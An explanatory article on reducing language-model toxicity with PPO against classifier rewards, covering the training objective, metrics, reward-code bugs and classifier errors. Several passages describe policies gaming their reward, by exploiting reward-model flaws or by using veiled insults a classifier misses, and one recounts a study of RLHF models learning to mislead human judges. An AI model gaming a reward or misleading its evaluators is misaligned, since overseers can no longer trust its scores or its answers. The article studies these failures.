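# Why reinforcement learning against a toxicity score can make some outputs more toxic

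## How a language model is trained to be less toxic by reinforcement learning

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text contains insults, threats and slurs, so the model sometimes writes similar text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a set of non-toxic openings and drew 25 continuations for each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic.

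Methods that reduce this rate are called detoxification. One of them is reinforcement learning. The model generates text, an automatic classifier scores it for toxicity, and the training algorithm makes text with low toxicity scores more likely and text with high scores less likely. The average toxicity score usually falls, often by a lot, but some outputs stay toxic or become more toxic, and occasionally the average itself rises. Any part of the training procedure can contribute to these failures.

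### What the classifier measures

Much of the research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make somebody leave the conversation. The service scores a short text from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. It also has separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes, but detoxification research mostly uses the general toxicity score.

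Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic, since Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. They argue that a score corresponds neither to how common toxicity is nor to how severe it is, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike real text. Their objection applies mainly to absolute claims, such as "this model is toxic 4% of the time". It mostly doesn't affect comparisons of one model before and after training, if both use the same version of the classifier. Such comparisons will soon need another tool, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

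### The training loop

Training starts with two copies of one pretrained model. It updates one copy, called the policy, and keeps the other, called the reference model, unchanged for comparison. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that the model writes one at a time.

Each round begins with a prompt, usually the first half of a sentence. A policy that never writes anything toxic in training has little to learn from, so Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* keeps only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3. The policy then continues the prompt by sampling each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the same prompt can give different outputs each time.

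Next, the reward classifier, a toxicity classifier whose score is used as the reward, scores the finished output. Perspective gives toxic text high scores and the algorithm pushes the reward up, so the score has to be reversed. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) used one minus the Perspective score. The classifier does not change during training, and in that paper's setup it had never been trained on the policy's own outputs.

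Usually the whole output gets a single reward, credited to its last token, so the algorithm has no direct information about which words caused a bad score. Wu and colleagues also tried giving a reward after every sentence, equal to the change in toxicity that sentence caused. To compare the two methods, they took the highest toxicity score among four outputs for each test prompt and averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 for GPT-2 before this training, 0.130 after training with one reward per output, and 0.081 with one reward per sentence.

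Before the update, the algorithm subtracts a KL penalty from the classifier's reward. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. For a single output, it is beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reward is 0.9, beta is 0.1, and the output is eight times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so the penalty is about 0.21 and the remaining reward is about 0.69.

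The last step is to update the policy, usually with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO uses an output's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. The baseline may be the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt, or a prediction by a second network. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) used the reward of the output that the policy writes when it always picks its most probable token. If that output earned 0.5, the output above has an advantage of 0.19, and PPO makes its tokens more probable. If the advantage were negative, PPO would make them less probable.

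PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that sampled it. Faal and colleagues set the limit to 0.1, so there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token in a good output by more than 10%, or from lowering that of a token in a bad output by more than 10%. Many small updates can still add up to a large change, so the KL penalty separately discourages total drift from the model as it was before training.

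### The objective

Over many rounds, the loop pushes the following quantity upward:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy is π, and the reference model is π₀. A prompt from the training set is x, an output the policy samples for it is y, and r(x, y) is the reward classifier's score, where higher means less toxic. E is the expected value, which is the average over training prompts and the policy's outputs for them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio from the worked example, averaged over prompts and the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Beta (β) sets the weight of the KL term relative to the reward, from zero, where only the classifier's score counts, to very large values, where training barely changes the policy.

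Beta can change during training. Faal and colleagues started it at 0.1 and set a target of 18 nats for the divergence (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). The algorithm raised beta by up to 1% whenever the measured divergence was above the target, and lowered it by up to 1% whenever the divergence was below. This target lets the policy differ considerably from the reference model. Over an output of 20 tokens, 18 nats is 0.9 per token, so the policy would typically make each token it picks about two and a half times as likely as the reference model would.

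The penalty helps prevent the policy from producing text that is inoffensive but useless. When Faal and colleagues removed it, the policy continued the prompt "Two Asian girls are talking about" with a few ordinary words and then repeated one meaningless fragment over and over. Other prompts produced similar results.

The reward term in the formula is an average, so a large gain on many prompts can outweigh a loss on a few. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods optimise average reward, and that methods that target bad outputs directly tend to reduce it somewhat. The formula also doesn't directly measure toxicity as people understand it. It uses a classifier's score and the distance from the original model, which itself wrote toxic text.

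### RealToxicityPrompts and its metrics

Most of the experiments take their prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset by Gehman and colleagues. They scored sentences from a large collection of English web pages with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, for example), because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. They then cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and about 77,000 do not. A non-toxic prompt often comes from a sentence whose second half was toxic. This makes the dataset a hard test, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter toxic text.

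Researchers test the policy on held-out prompts, which are not used in training. The policy generates several outputs for each prompt, and an evaluation classifier, which may or may not be the reward classifier, scores them.

- The mean score is the average over all outputs.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among the outputs for each prompt and averages these maxima over prompts.
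- Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one output scores 0.5 or more.

Suppose a model writes four outputs for each of two prompts. The first prompt's outputs score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the second's all score 0.2. The mean is 0.25, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.55 and the probability of toxicity is 0.5. The one output that scores 0.9 has little effect on the mean but largely determines the other two figures, which is why Gehman and colleagues preferred them.

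Both of those figures depend on how many outputs the tester draws. A policy that produces toxic output 3% of the time on every prompt has a probability of toxicity of about 11% with four outputs and about 53% with 25. Gehman and colleagues drew 25, Faal and colleagues 20, and Wu and colleagues four, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### A run that worked

In an experiment by Faal and colleagues, the training loop worked as its designers hoped. The experiment is now dated, since the policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and generated at most 20 tokens at a time. But the paper documents the run well, and its reward classifier was built more carefully than most.

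Toxicity classifiers tend to mark harmless text as toxic when it mentions a group that people often attack, such as Muslims or Black people. A policy trained on such a classifier's scores may learn to avoid mentioning the group as well as abusing it. Faal and colleagues designed their classifier with this known bias in mind. They started from BERT, a language model built for analysing text, and trained it on about 1.8 million reader comments that human raters had labelled for Jigsaw. For the main task, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, and as non-toxic if none had.

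They then added five further tasks on the same network. One was to name the type of toxicity (threat, insult, obscenity and so on), and the other four were to recognise mentions of gender, religion, race or ethnicity, and sexual orientation. Having to represent identity separately was meant to make the network less likely to treat it as a sign of abuse. The resulting classifier caught 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for one trained on the main task alone, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%. These figures cover all comments together, so they do not show directly that the bias against identity terms shrank.

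The test used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 20 outputs for each, or 80,000 in all. Perspective, a different classifier from the one used for the reward, scored the outputs. The test was repeated on prompts from BOLD, a dataset of sentence openings for measuring bias. The relevant prompts concern people of a given gender or ethnic group, or a religion, and the policy had not trained on them.

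| Prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, before → after | Probability of toxicity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxic | 0.642 → 0.174 | 0.700 → 0.040 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxic | 0.357 → 0.118 | 0.234 → 0.005 |
| BOLD, women | 0.525 → 0.223 | 0.525 → 0.022 |
| BOLD, men | 0.493 → 0.215 | 0.434 → 0.020 |
| BOLD, European Americans | 0.462 → 0.214 | 0.374 → 0.018 |
| BOLD, African Americans | 0.499 → 0.220 | 0.447 → 0.018 |
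| BOLD, Asian Americans | 0.455 → 0.220 | 0.375 → 0.034 |
| BOLD, Latino Americans | 0.505 → 0.233 | 0.430 → 0.020 |
| BOLD, religions | 0.493 → 0.243 | 0.453 → 0.020 |

Every row improved by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. A separate classifier scored the outputs, so the policy cannot have learned only the quirks of its reward, though two classifiers built on Jigsaw's definition may well share some errors.

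However, the gains were uneven. Before training, prompts about Asian Americans had one of the lowest probabilities of toxicity in the BOLD rows. Afterwards they had the highest, nearly twice that of prompts about African Americans. The trained policy also had a higher expected maximum toxicity on BOLD's neutral openings than on the openly toxic prompts of RealToxicityPrompts. Perhaps the policy improved most on the kind of prompt it had trained on, or perhaps Perspective still gives text a higher toxicity score when it mentions a group. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The text generated from the religion prompts also became less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 71 to 95.

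More recently, in 2025 and 2026, developers have mostly made detoxification part of post-training, which *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the stage that adapts a pretrained model to dialogue, instructions and safety requirements together. Work on toxicity alone often uses DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reports that DPO cut the toxicity rate from 0.23 to 0.11 when a text classifier chose the preferred outputs. In *Text Detoxification*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each output with others for the same prompt, to train models of seven and eight billion parameters to rewrite toxic sentences. They rewarded the models for keeping the meaning as well as for removing the toxicity.

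PPO against a toxicity classifier is now used mainly as a baseline, as in *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), and as a testbed for new training methods, as in *RL-IF* (2026). Both still use an automatic score in place of a human judgement.

### Three quantities, and three ways for toxicity to increase

People easily confuse three quantities in a detoxification run. The first is the reward on training prompts, which the algorithm directly increases. The second is the toxicity score on held-out prompts, which papers report. The third is human-judged toxicity, the share of outputs that human raters call toxic, which is the one people care about.

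The training reward and the held-out score can differ because they use different prompts or different classifiers. Either can also differ from human judgement, because classifiers make mistakes. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and agreed with Perspective 80% of the time. If the same classifier supplies both the reward and the test score, toxic outputs that it wrongly rates as non-toxic raise the reward and also improve the reported result.

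Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective both as the training reward and to measure the results, but they also collected human ratings. They trained one copy of GPT-2 with PPO and another with their own algorithm, Quark, which sorts outputs into bands by reward and trains the model to produce outputs like those in the top band. By Perspective's scores, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.520 to 0.044 with PPO and to 0.035 with Quark. Human raters, comparing outputs in pairs, found Quark's output less toxic than the original model's in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, so the ratings and Perspective's scores both showed a reduction. Most pairs were ties, as one would expect when a single output is usually harmless. Raters favored Quark and PPO equally often, in 12% of pairs each, although Perspective had scored Quark's output as less toxic. Faal and colleagues report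 no human ratings, so their run is strong evidence about the held-out score but only indirect evidence about what readers would think.

"Toxicity increased" can accordingly mean three different things.

"More toxic" can mean that the average held-out toxicity score is higher after training than before, which is the easiest case to notice. This happened with two of the rival methods that Faal and colleagues tested, neither of which used reinforcement learning. PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes, raised expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.357 to 0.426. DExperts, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of "expert" and "anti-expert" models, raised expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.642 to 0.684 but lowered the probability of toxicity on the same prompts from 0.700 to 0.668. Whether DExperts made GPT-2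 more toxic on those prompts therefore depends on the metric, and any such claim has to specify which one it uses.

Outputs for some prompts can become more toxic even as the average toxicity falls. Suppose that 90 prompts out of 100 improve from a mean score of 0.30 to 0.10, and ten worsen from 0.20 to 0.60. The overall mean drops from 0.29 to 0.15, so the run looks like a success. Expected maximum toxicity and probability of toxicity can hide the same problem, because they take the worst output for each prompt and then average or count over prompts. In the run by Faal and colleagues, 80 of the 2,000 toxic prompts (4%) still led to a toxic output after training. Before training, about 600 of the 2,000 had led to none. The published averages don't show whether any of the 80 were among those 600. Finding out would require comparing the policy with the reference model prompt by prompt.

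Finally, it can mean that human-judged toxicity rises while the score falls. A policy might replace swearing with veiled insults that the classifier scores as harmless. The training reward and the held-out score would both improve, possibly on every prompt, even though people would find the text more toxic. Detecting this requires human raters, or at least a classifier that makes different mistakes, because a further breakdown of the same scores would not reveal it.

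## Programming errors that reward toxic text

Toxicity can rise because of a mistake in the code that computes the reward. PPO trains the model to increase whatever reward the code returns, even if a higher reward doesn't correspond to harmless text. Such mistakes often produce no error message. For example, in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a reward function that never received one of its inputs returned zero.

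### A reversed sign at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the clearest case. The researchers were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a positive tone. Human raters picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model trained on their choices supplied the reward. Then someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code.

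The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The raters did so, and the reward model learned from them which text was worst. With the sign reversed, training rewarded the policy most for exactly that text, and it soon wrote nothing but explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when the run had finished.

The output was also fluent, which surprised the researchers because a reversed reward usually produces incoherent text. It was fluent because of how PPO combines the reward and the KL penalty into a single total, r − βk, where r is the reward model's rating of an output and βk is the output's KL penalty.

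| What the bug reverses | Total the policy maximises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | r − βk | Well-rated, natural text |
| The whole total | −r + βk | Gibberish |
| The whole total, and the KL penalty inside it | −r − βk | Badly rated, natural text |

In the middle row, the penalty for moving away from the reference model has become a bonus. This bonus can grow very large, because the reference model would almost never write certain strings of tokens. The bonus soon outweighs the rating, and the policy drifts towards those strings.

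OpenAI's bug also reversed the KL penalty, so the two reversals cancelled out for that term. The accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), describes the model as "still regularizing towards natural language". OpenAI did not show the arithmetic, but the bottom row fits both descriptions.

A policy can also produce gibberish without a bonus for drifting. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that it can end up writing nonsense by exploiting flaws in the reward model. The repeated fragments that Faal and colleagues got after removing the KL penalty are an example.

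A single mistake can put a detoxification run in the bottom row of the table. If a programmer forgets to subtract the Perspective score from one when turning it into a reward, the policy gets a higher reward for more toxic text, while the KL penalty still has the correct sign and keeps the text close to normal English. The average reward would rise during training, just as it does in a successful run.

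### A label-order error in a popular course

A less obvious error appeared in a lab from *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, an online course by DeepLearning.AI and Amazon Web Services with more than 436,000 enrolments. Learners use PPO to train FLAN-T5, a Google language model, to write less toxic summaries of everyday dialogues. The reward comes from a hate speech classifier made by Meta.

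For each text, the classifier produces two numbers called logits, one for the label "nothate" and one for "hate". The classifier predicts the label with the higher logit, and a larger gap between the two means more confidence. The lab is supposed to use the "nothate" logit as the reward.

A learner reported the problem on the course's forum, in a thread called *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop*. The training code always treats the first item of the classifier's output as the "nothate" logit, but the output lists the labels by score, with the highest first. The reward is therefore right for harmless text, where "nothate" comes first, but for toxic text "hate" comes first and the code uses the "hate" logit as the reward.

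*Fine-Tuning FLAN-T5 with Reinforcement Learning (PPO) and PEFT to Generate Less-Toxic Summaries* (Fernando, 2023) confirms this with code and printed results from the same exercise. An early cell reads the classifier's raw output, where "nothate" always comes first, and correctly assigns a reward of −0.692 to a rude remark about a film. The training loop instead uses a Hugging Face "pipeline", a convenience function wrapped around the same classifier. For the same remark, the pipeline's printed output starts with a "hate" score of 0.372, which the loop would therefore use as the reward.

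The first two rows below come from Fernando's notebook and the third from the forum thread.

| Text | Probability of "hate" | Intended reward | Reward from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless remark about a film | 0.004 | 3.114 | 3.114 |
| Rude remark about a film | 0.744 | −0.692 | 0.372 |
| More strongly toxic text | 0.997 | −3.157 | 2.815 |

Since the first item of a list sorted from high to low is always the largest, the faulty code computes

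faulty reward = max(nothate logit, hate logit)

In these examples, the two logits are roughly equal in size and opposite in sign. When the classifier is completely unsure, the logits are equal, so both are close to zero. The faulty reward is lowest there and rises as text becomes either clearly harmless or clearly hateful.

Unlike with a reversed sign, harmless text still earns the highest reward in the table, but strongly toxic text earns only 0.30 less when it should earn 6.27 less. The error also reverses the order of the two toxic texts. Going from the rude remark to the strongly toxic text should lower the policy's reward by 2.47, but instead raises it by 2.44.

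The direction in which the policy moves then depends on which outputs it samples. Suppose it writes four summaries of one dialogue, and the baseline is their average reward. Three are as rude as the remark about the film and the fourth is strongly toxic. The average faulty reward is 0.98, so the strongly toxic summary has an advantage of 1.83 and PPO makes it more probable. With the intended reward, its advantage would have been −1.85. If the fourth summary is harmless instead, its advantage under the faulty code is 2.06, and PPO pushes the policy towards harmless text, as intended. A policy that often writes borderline text could therefore become more toxic or less toxic.

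A change in Hugging Face's software may explain the mistake in the lab. Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, an older example, has a very similar training loop, which also picks its reward by position. That was safe because the pipeline option it used always listed "NEGATIVE" first and "POSITIVE" second, for good and bad reviews alike. Hugging Face later replaced this option with `top_k`, which also sorts the results, according to the developers' note in SemanticDiff's *Adding `top_k` argument to `text-classification` pipeline*. The name suggests only a limit on the number of results. A programmer who switched to `top_k` but kept the old way of reading the output would get no warning.

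Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial uses the same Meta classifier without the pipeline. It avoids this fault because it reads the first logit directly from the network, where the order never changes. Reading the score by name is also safe. Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* does this in a sentiment example, where it selects the score labelled "POSITIVE" wherever it appears in the list, and the corrected code in the forum thread does the same with "nothate".

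### How much the label error mattered

Some learners, including Chris in *Reinforcement learning made my lab model MORE toxic*, reported that their model's toxicity score rose after training. The label error is probably not the main reason. Elemento, the forum member who posted the corrected code, replied that the error would not have caused many problems in this lab because almost all of the texts are non-toxic. For those texts, "nothate" comes first and the code is correct.

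The lab's material supports this reply. Its dialogues are about things like trying on hats, confirming a flight and registering at a clinic. Even when text is chosen to be toxic, the classifier doesn't always score "hate" above "nothate". In *Potential Review Needed for Notebook Lab 3*, a learner tried the sentence the course video uses as its example of toxic text. The classifier gave it a "nothate" logit of 4.697, higher than the 3.114 it gave the harmless remark about the film.

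The training run is also very short, with 160 summaries (ten batches of 16) in Fernando's notebook. If the classifier put "hate" first for 1% of them, the error would affect one or two summaries. Nobody in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop* reported comparing the faulty and corrected versions, so the error's actual effect on the lab is unknown. The error would matter far more with prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, such as those in RealToxicityPrompts.

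Such cases would be hard to find in the notebook's results. The notebook ends by printing a table of each summary's reward before and after training, but the code for this table also picks the first item, so a reward of 2.8 could belong to a pleasant summary or a hateful one. The notebook's separate toxicity score avoids this error because its code looks up the "hate" label by name.

### Giving the classifier the wrong text

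While looking into the label error, the course's staff also noticed that the code joins the source dialogue and the summary, and the classifier scores them as one text. A staff member wrote in *Mistake in Lab 3 training loop* that a toxic dialogue can lower the score even when the summary is no longer toxic.

Most of the text that determines the reward is the dialogue, which the policy cannot change. The lab uses dialogues of 200 to 1,000 characters, while a typical summary is a sentence or two. A harmless summary of an angry argument may therefore earn a lower reward than a nasty summary of a friendly chat.

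A good baseline removes part of this problem. If PPO compares several summaries of the same dialogue, that dialogue is part of every scored text, so only the differences between the summaries count. But the dialogue can still obscure those differences. The lab's baseline is instead a prediction by a small added network, which has only ten batches to learn what reward to expect from each dialogue.

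The two errors can also combine. An angry dialogue might make "hate" the first label whatever the summary contains. The faulty code would then use the "hate" logit as the reward, so a summary that made the whole text more hateful would get a higher reward than one that made it less hateful. This follows from the code, but nobody has shown that it happened in the lab.

Scoring the prompt along with the output is sometimes reasonable. The answer "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about library books and vicious after a question about which immigrants to shoot, but a classifier that receives only the answer gives it the same score in both cases. Hugging Face's older sentiment example also scores the prompt and output together, but its prompt is fewer than eight tokens from the start of a film review and its output is a continuation of up to 15 tokens, so the policy writes much of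 the scored text. For a summary of a long dialogue, scoring the summary alone is closer to what the designer wants to measure. When Hugging Face compared the toxicity of several untrained models for its detoxification tutorial, it scored the outputs without the prompts.

Giving the reward model too little text can do as much damage as giving it too much. This is the central issue in a dispute over *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 ICLR paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper reports that RLHF made models better at convincing human judges that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate, and it presents this as a side effect of ordinary training. The experiments are not about toxicity, but a detoxification run that goes wrong raises the same question of whether the training method or the code around it caused the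 harm.

Researchers who re-ran the paper's code in 2025 blamed much of the result on the code. In one of the tasks, the policy reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. The code cut the stories very short. The researchers checked the shortened stories with GPT-4o, which judged that nearly nine in ten no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the story. It could favour arguments that sounded convincing, but it could not check them against the story. In the researchers' runs of the original setup, the policy ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

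They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% at the end of the original run. The reward rose too, now because the policy was right more often.

The missing text may not be the whole explanation. In another run, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as they had expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the right answers, while the new model or prompts may explain why the misleading pattern disappeared. The researchers re-ran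 only one of the paper's setups and did not repeat its tests with human judges.

The researchers replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate human judges who have no time to read a long source, and that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long texts. Their critics objected that the paper never mentions these choices, and that a developer who found them in a real training system would treat them as serious bugs. Even if the choices were deliberate, the reward in the experiment could not depend on whether an answer was true to the story. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does when the reward model has the information it needs.

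## What toxicity classifiers get wrong

Even if the code is correct, the reward includes the classifier's mistakes. The classifier can give harmless text a high toxicity score (a false positive) or toxic text a low one (missed toxicity).

### How a classifier learns to score text

Developers collect many comments and ask people to rate how toxic each one is. For Civil Comments, an archive of comments from news sites, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, note that a comment usually had four raters, who never saw what it was replying to. Developers turn each comment's votes into a target, such as 0.75 if three of four raters chose a toxic option, and train a neural network to predict the target from the text. Some first round the target to yes or no.

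A toxicity classifier learns how likely people are to call a text toxic, not how severe the text is, so a crude joke full of swearing can score higher than a calmly worded threat.

Near the top of the scale, the score barely separates one toxic text from another. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) found that Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, gave very different toxic outputs almost identical scores of 0.995 or more. If the reward is one minus the score, a policy that lowers an output's score from 0.999 to 0.995 gains only 0.004. The same change moves the gap between a classifier's two logits by about 1.6, which may be why Hugging Face found that training converged more smoothly when the reward was a raw logit instead of a probability. But a logit still measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the toxicity.

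### Why model outputs are unfamiliar text

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that Perspective was trained on forum and discussion comments, so using it to score a language model's output goes beyond both its training data and its intended use. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) makes the same point about toxicity classifiers in general.

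Some of the differences between classifier scores and human ratings come from how the test is run. Many experiments stop each output after 20 tokens, which can cut a word in half. If "assistant" is cut to "ass", the classifier may score the fragment as an insult. Twenty tokens can also be too little text for anyone to judge. When Welbl and colleagues used longer outputs and removed unfinished sentences, Perspective tended to agree better with human raters.

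Toxic text written by models also differs from toxic text written by people. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The models kept reusing a small set of insults. Other models trained on this text to rewrite toxic sentences politely did up to 30% worse than models trained on human-written examples. The study did not test classifiers, but a classifier trained on human text faces the same mismatch in reverse when it scores model text.

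### False positives

The best-known false positives come from words for groups of people. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes how this happened to Perspective. Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels, and the model did well on its test data, but users found that it gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned an identity. A second audit showed that most training comments with terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic. Even if every label was correct, the model would still learn that the words themselves predict toxicity.

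The problem persists in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, with about five million queries. One experiment replaced a word for a marginalised group with its counterpart for a dominant group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. In another experiment, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 6% of the false positives examined for Perspective, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services.

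Classifiers also give higher scores to some dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias came from the labels. Welbl and colleagues found that Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in what they call White Aligned English. That gap alone doesn't prove bias, since the two sets of tweets may differ in content as well as dialect.

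Text that quotes abuse or argues against it uses many of the same words as abuse. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, replies opposing hate speech made up 6% to 9% of the false positives examined, and factual statements about a group made up 9% to 35%.

Large language models have introduced a less obvious error, a tendency to rate harmless comments as toxic when they contain words like "you". Yue and Vance asked Claude Haiku 5.5 to rate news comments that human raters had called non-toxic. Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models the researchers tested had this bias on news comments. Haiku also had it on Reddit,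 Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in chatbot dialogues, so it may matter less for a policy that writes like an assistant.

### Missed toxicity

Classifiers miss toxic text most often when the insult is implied. In the same audit of commercial services, Perspective missed 20.9% of toxic texts from Civil Comments, where the abuse is mostly explicit. It missed 55% in SBIC, a collection of human-written text with many implied stereotypes, and 75.4% in ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implied hate written by a language model. One ToxiGen sentence claims, without using a slur or naming a group, that people's worth depends on how much melanin they have in their skin. Words such as "lucky" and "health" also lowered the scores of hateful sentences.

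The 75.4% figure somewhat overstates the harm to training. It is based on how many toxic sentences score below a cut-off, while reinforcement learning uses the score itself. Perspective still gave the toxic sentence the higher score in about 83% of random pairs of one toxic and one harmless sentence from ToxiGen. A policy trained on these scores would usually earn more reward for the harmless sentence, but in about one pair in six it would earn at least as much for the toxic one.

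Newer models also miss toxic text, some of it quite explicit. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models on template sentences in which only the target group changed. Hy4 Preview missed hate aimed at women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences aimed at other groups, and DeepSeek missed it 4.4 points more often. One of the sentences Hy4 missed was "Women are just so sickening." In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a language model used to find toxic posts about AI missed 24 of the 112 that people had marked. Ten of the 24 used sarcasm or mild derision.

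Some toxicity depends on text that the classifier isn't given, such as the question when only the answer is scored. But supplying the context doesn't always help. Given the comment being replied to, Haiku flagged 72% of toxic replies but also 27.5% of harmless ones.

Toxicity classifiers are also limited by language. Perspective API lists 18 supported languages, and Hartmann and colleagues note that studies often find moderation algorithms less accurate outside English. A multilingual policy can therefore write insults that its reward classifier never learned to recognise.

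### How often current classifiers are wrong

Yue and Vance compared classifiers on 1.25 million Civil Comments posts. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic, which was true of 7.6%.

| Classifier | Training data | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Wikipedia discussions | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| Detoxify-unbiased | Civil Comments | 30.5% | 1.8% |
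| s-nlp RoBERTa | Jigsaw datasets, including Civil Comments | 23.8% | 2.7% |
| CardiffNLP offensive-language model | Tweets | 22.6% | 10.4% |
| Dynabench hate speech model | Hate speech examples | 84.0% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General language model | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (5% sample) | General language model | 25.5% | 23.2% |
| One human rater, compared with the others | n/a | 40.5% | 6.5% |

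Detoxify-unbiased and s-nlp RoBERTa were trained on labels from this corpus, so their error rates are probably higher on text unlike their training data.

Meta's Dynabench model supplies the reward in both the course lab and Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial. Of 1,000 comments like these, it would flag about 66, of which only 12 would be toxic. The comparison is a little unfair because the model was built to find hate speech, which is narrower than toxicity, and many of the comments it missed may have been merely rude. But the lab and the tutorial use it to reduce toxicity in general, and training against it does little to discourage insults that it doesn't flag.

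A classifier's error rate depends heavily on the test. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed none of the toxic sentences in their ToxiGen test and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. Yue and Vance found that the same model missed 64% of toxic news comments when they let it flag only as many comments as the human raters had. ToxiGen came out two years before the model, so it may have been in the model's training data.

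Toxicity can be easier to classify in a narrow setting. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) checked a language model's labels for discussions among programmers. Only four of 4,800 conversations labelled non-toxic were toxic, and seven of 200 labelled toxic were harmless. However, the check excluded conversations whose labels a separate validator had already flagged as likely errors.

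### What human raters found after detoxification

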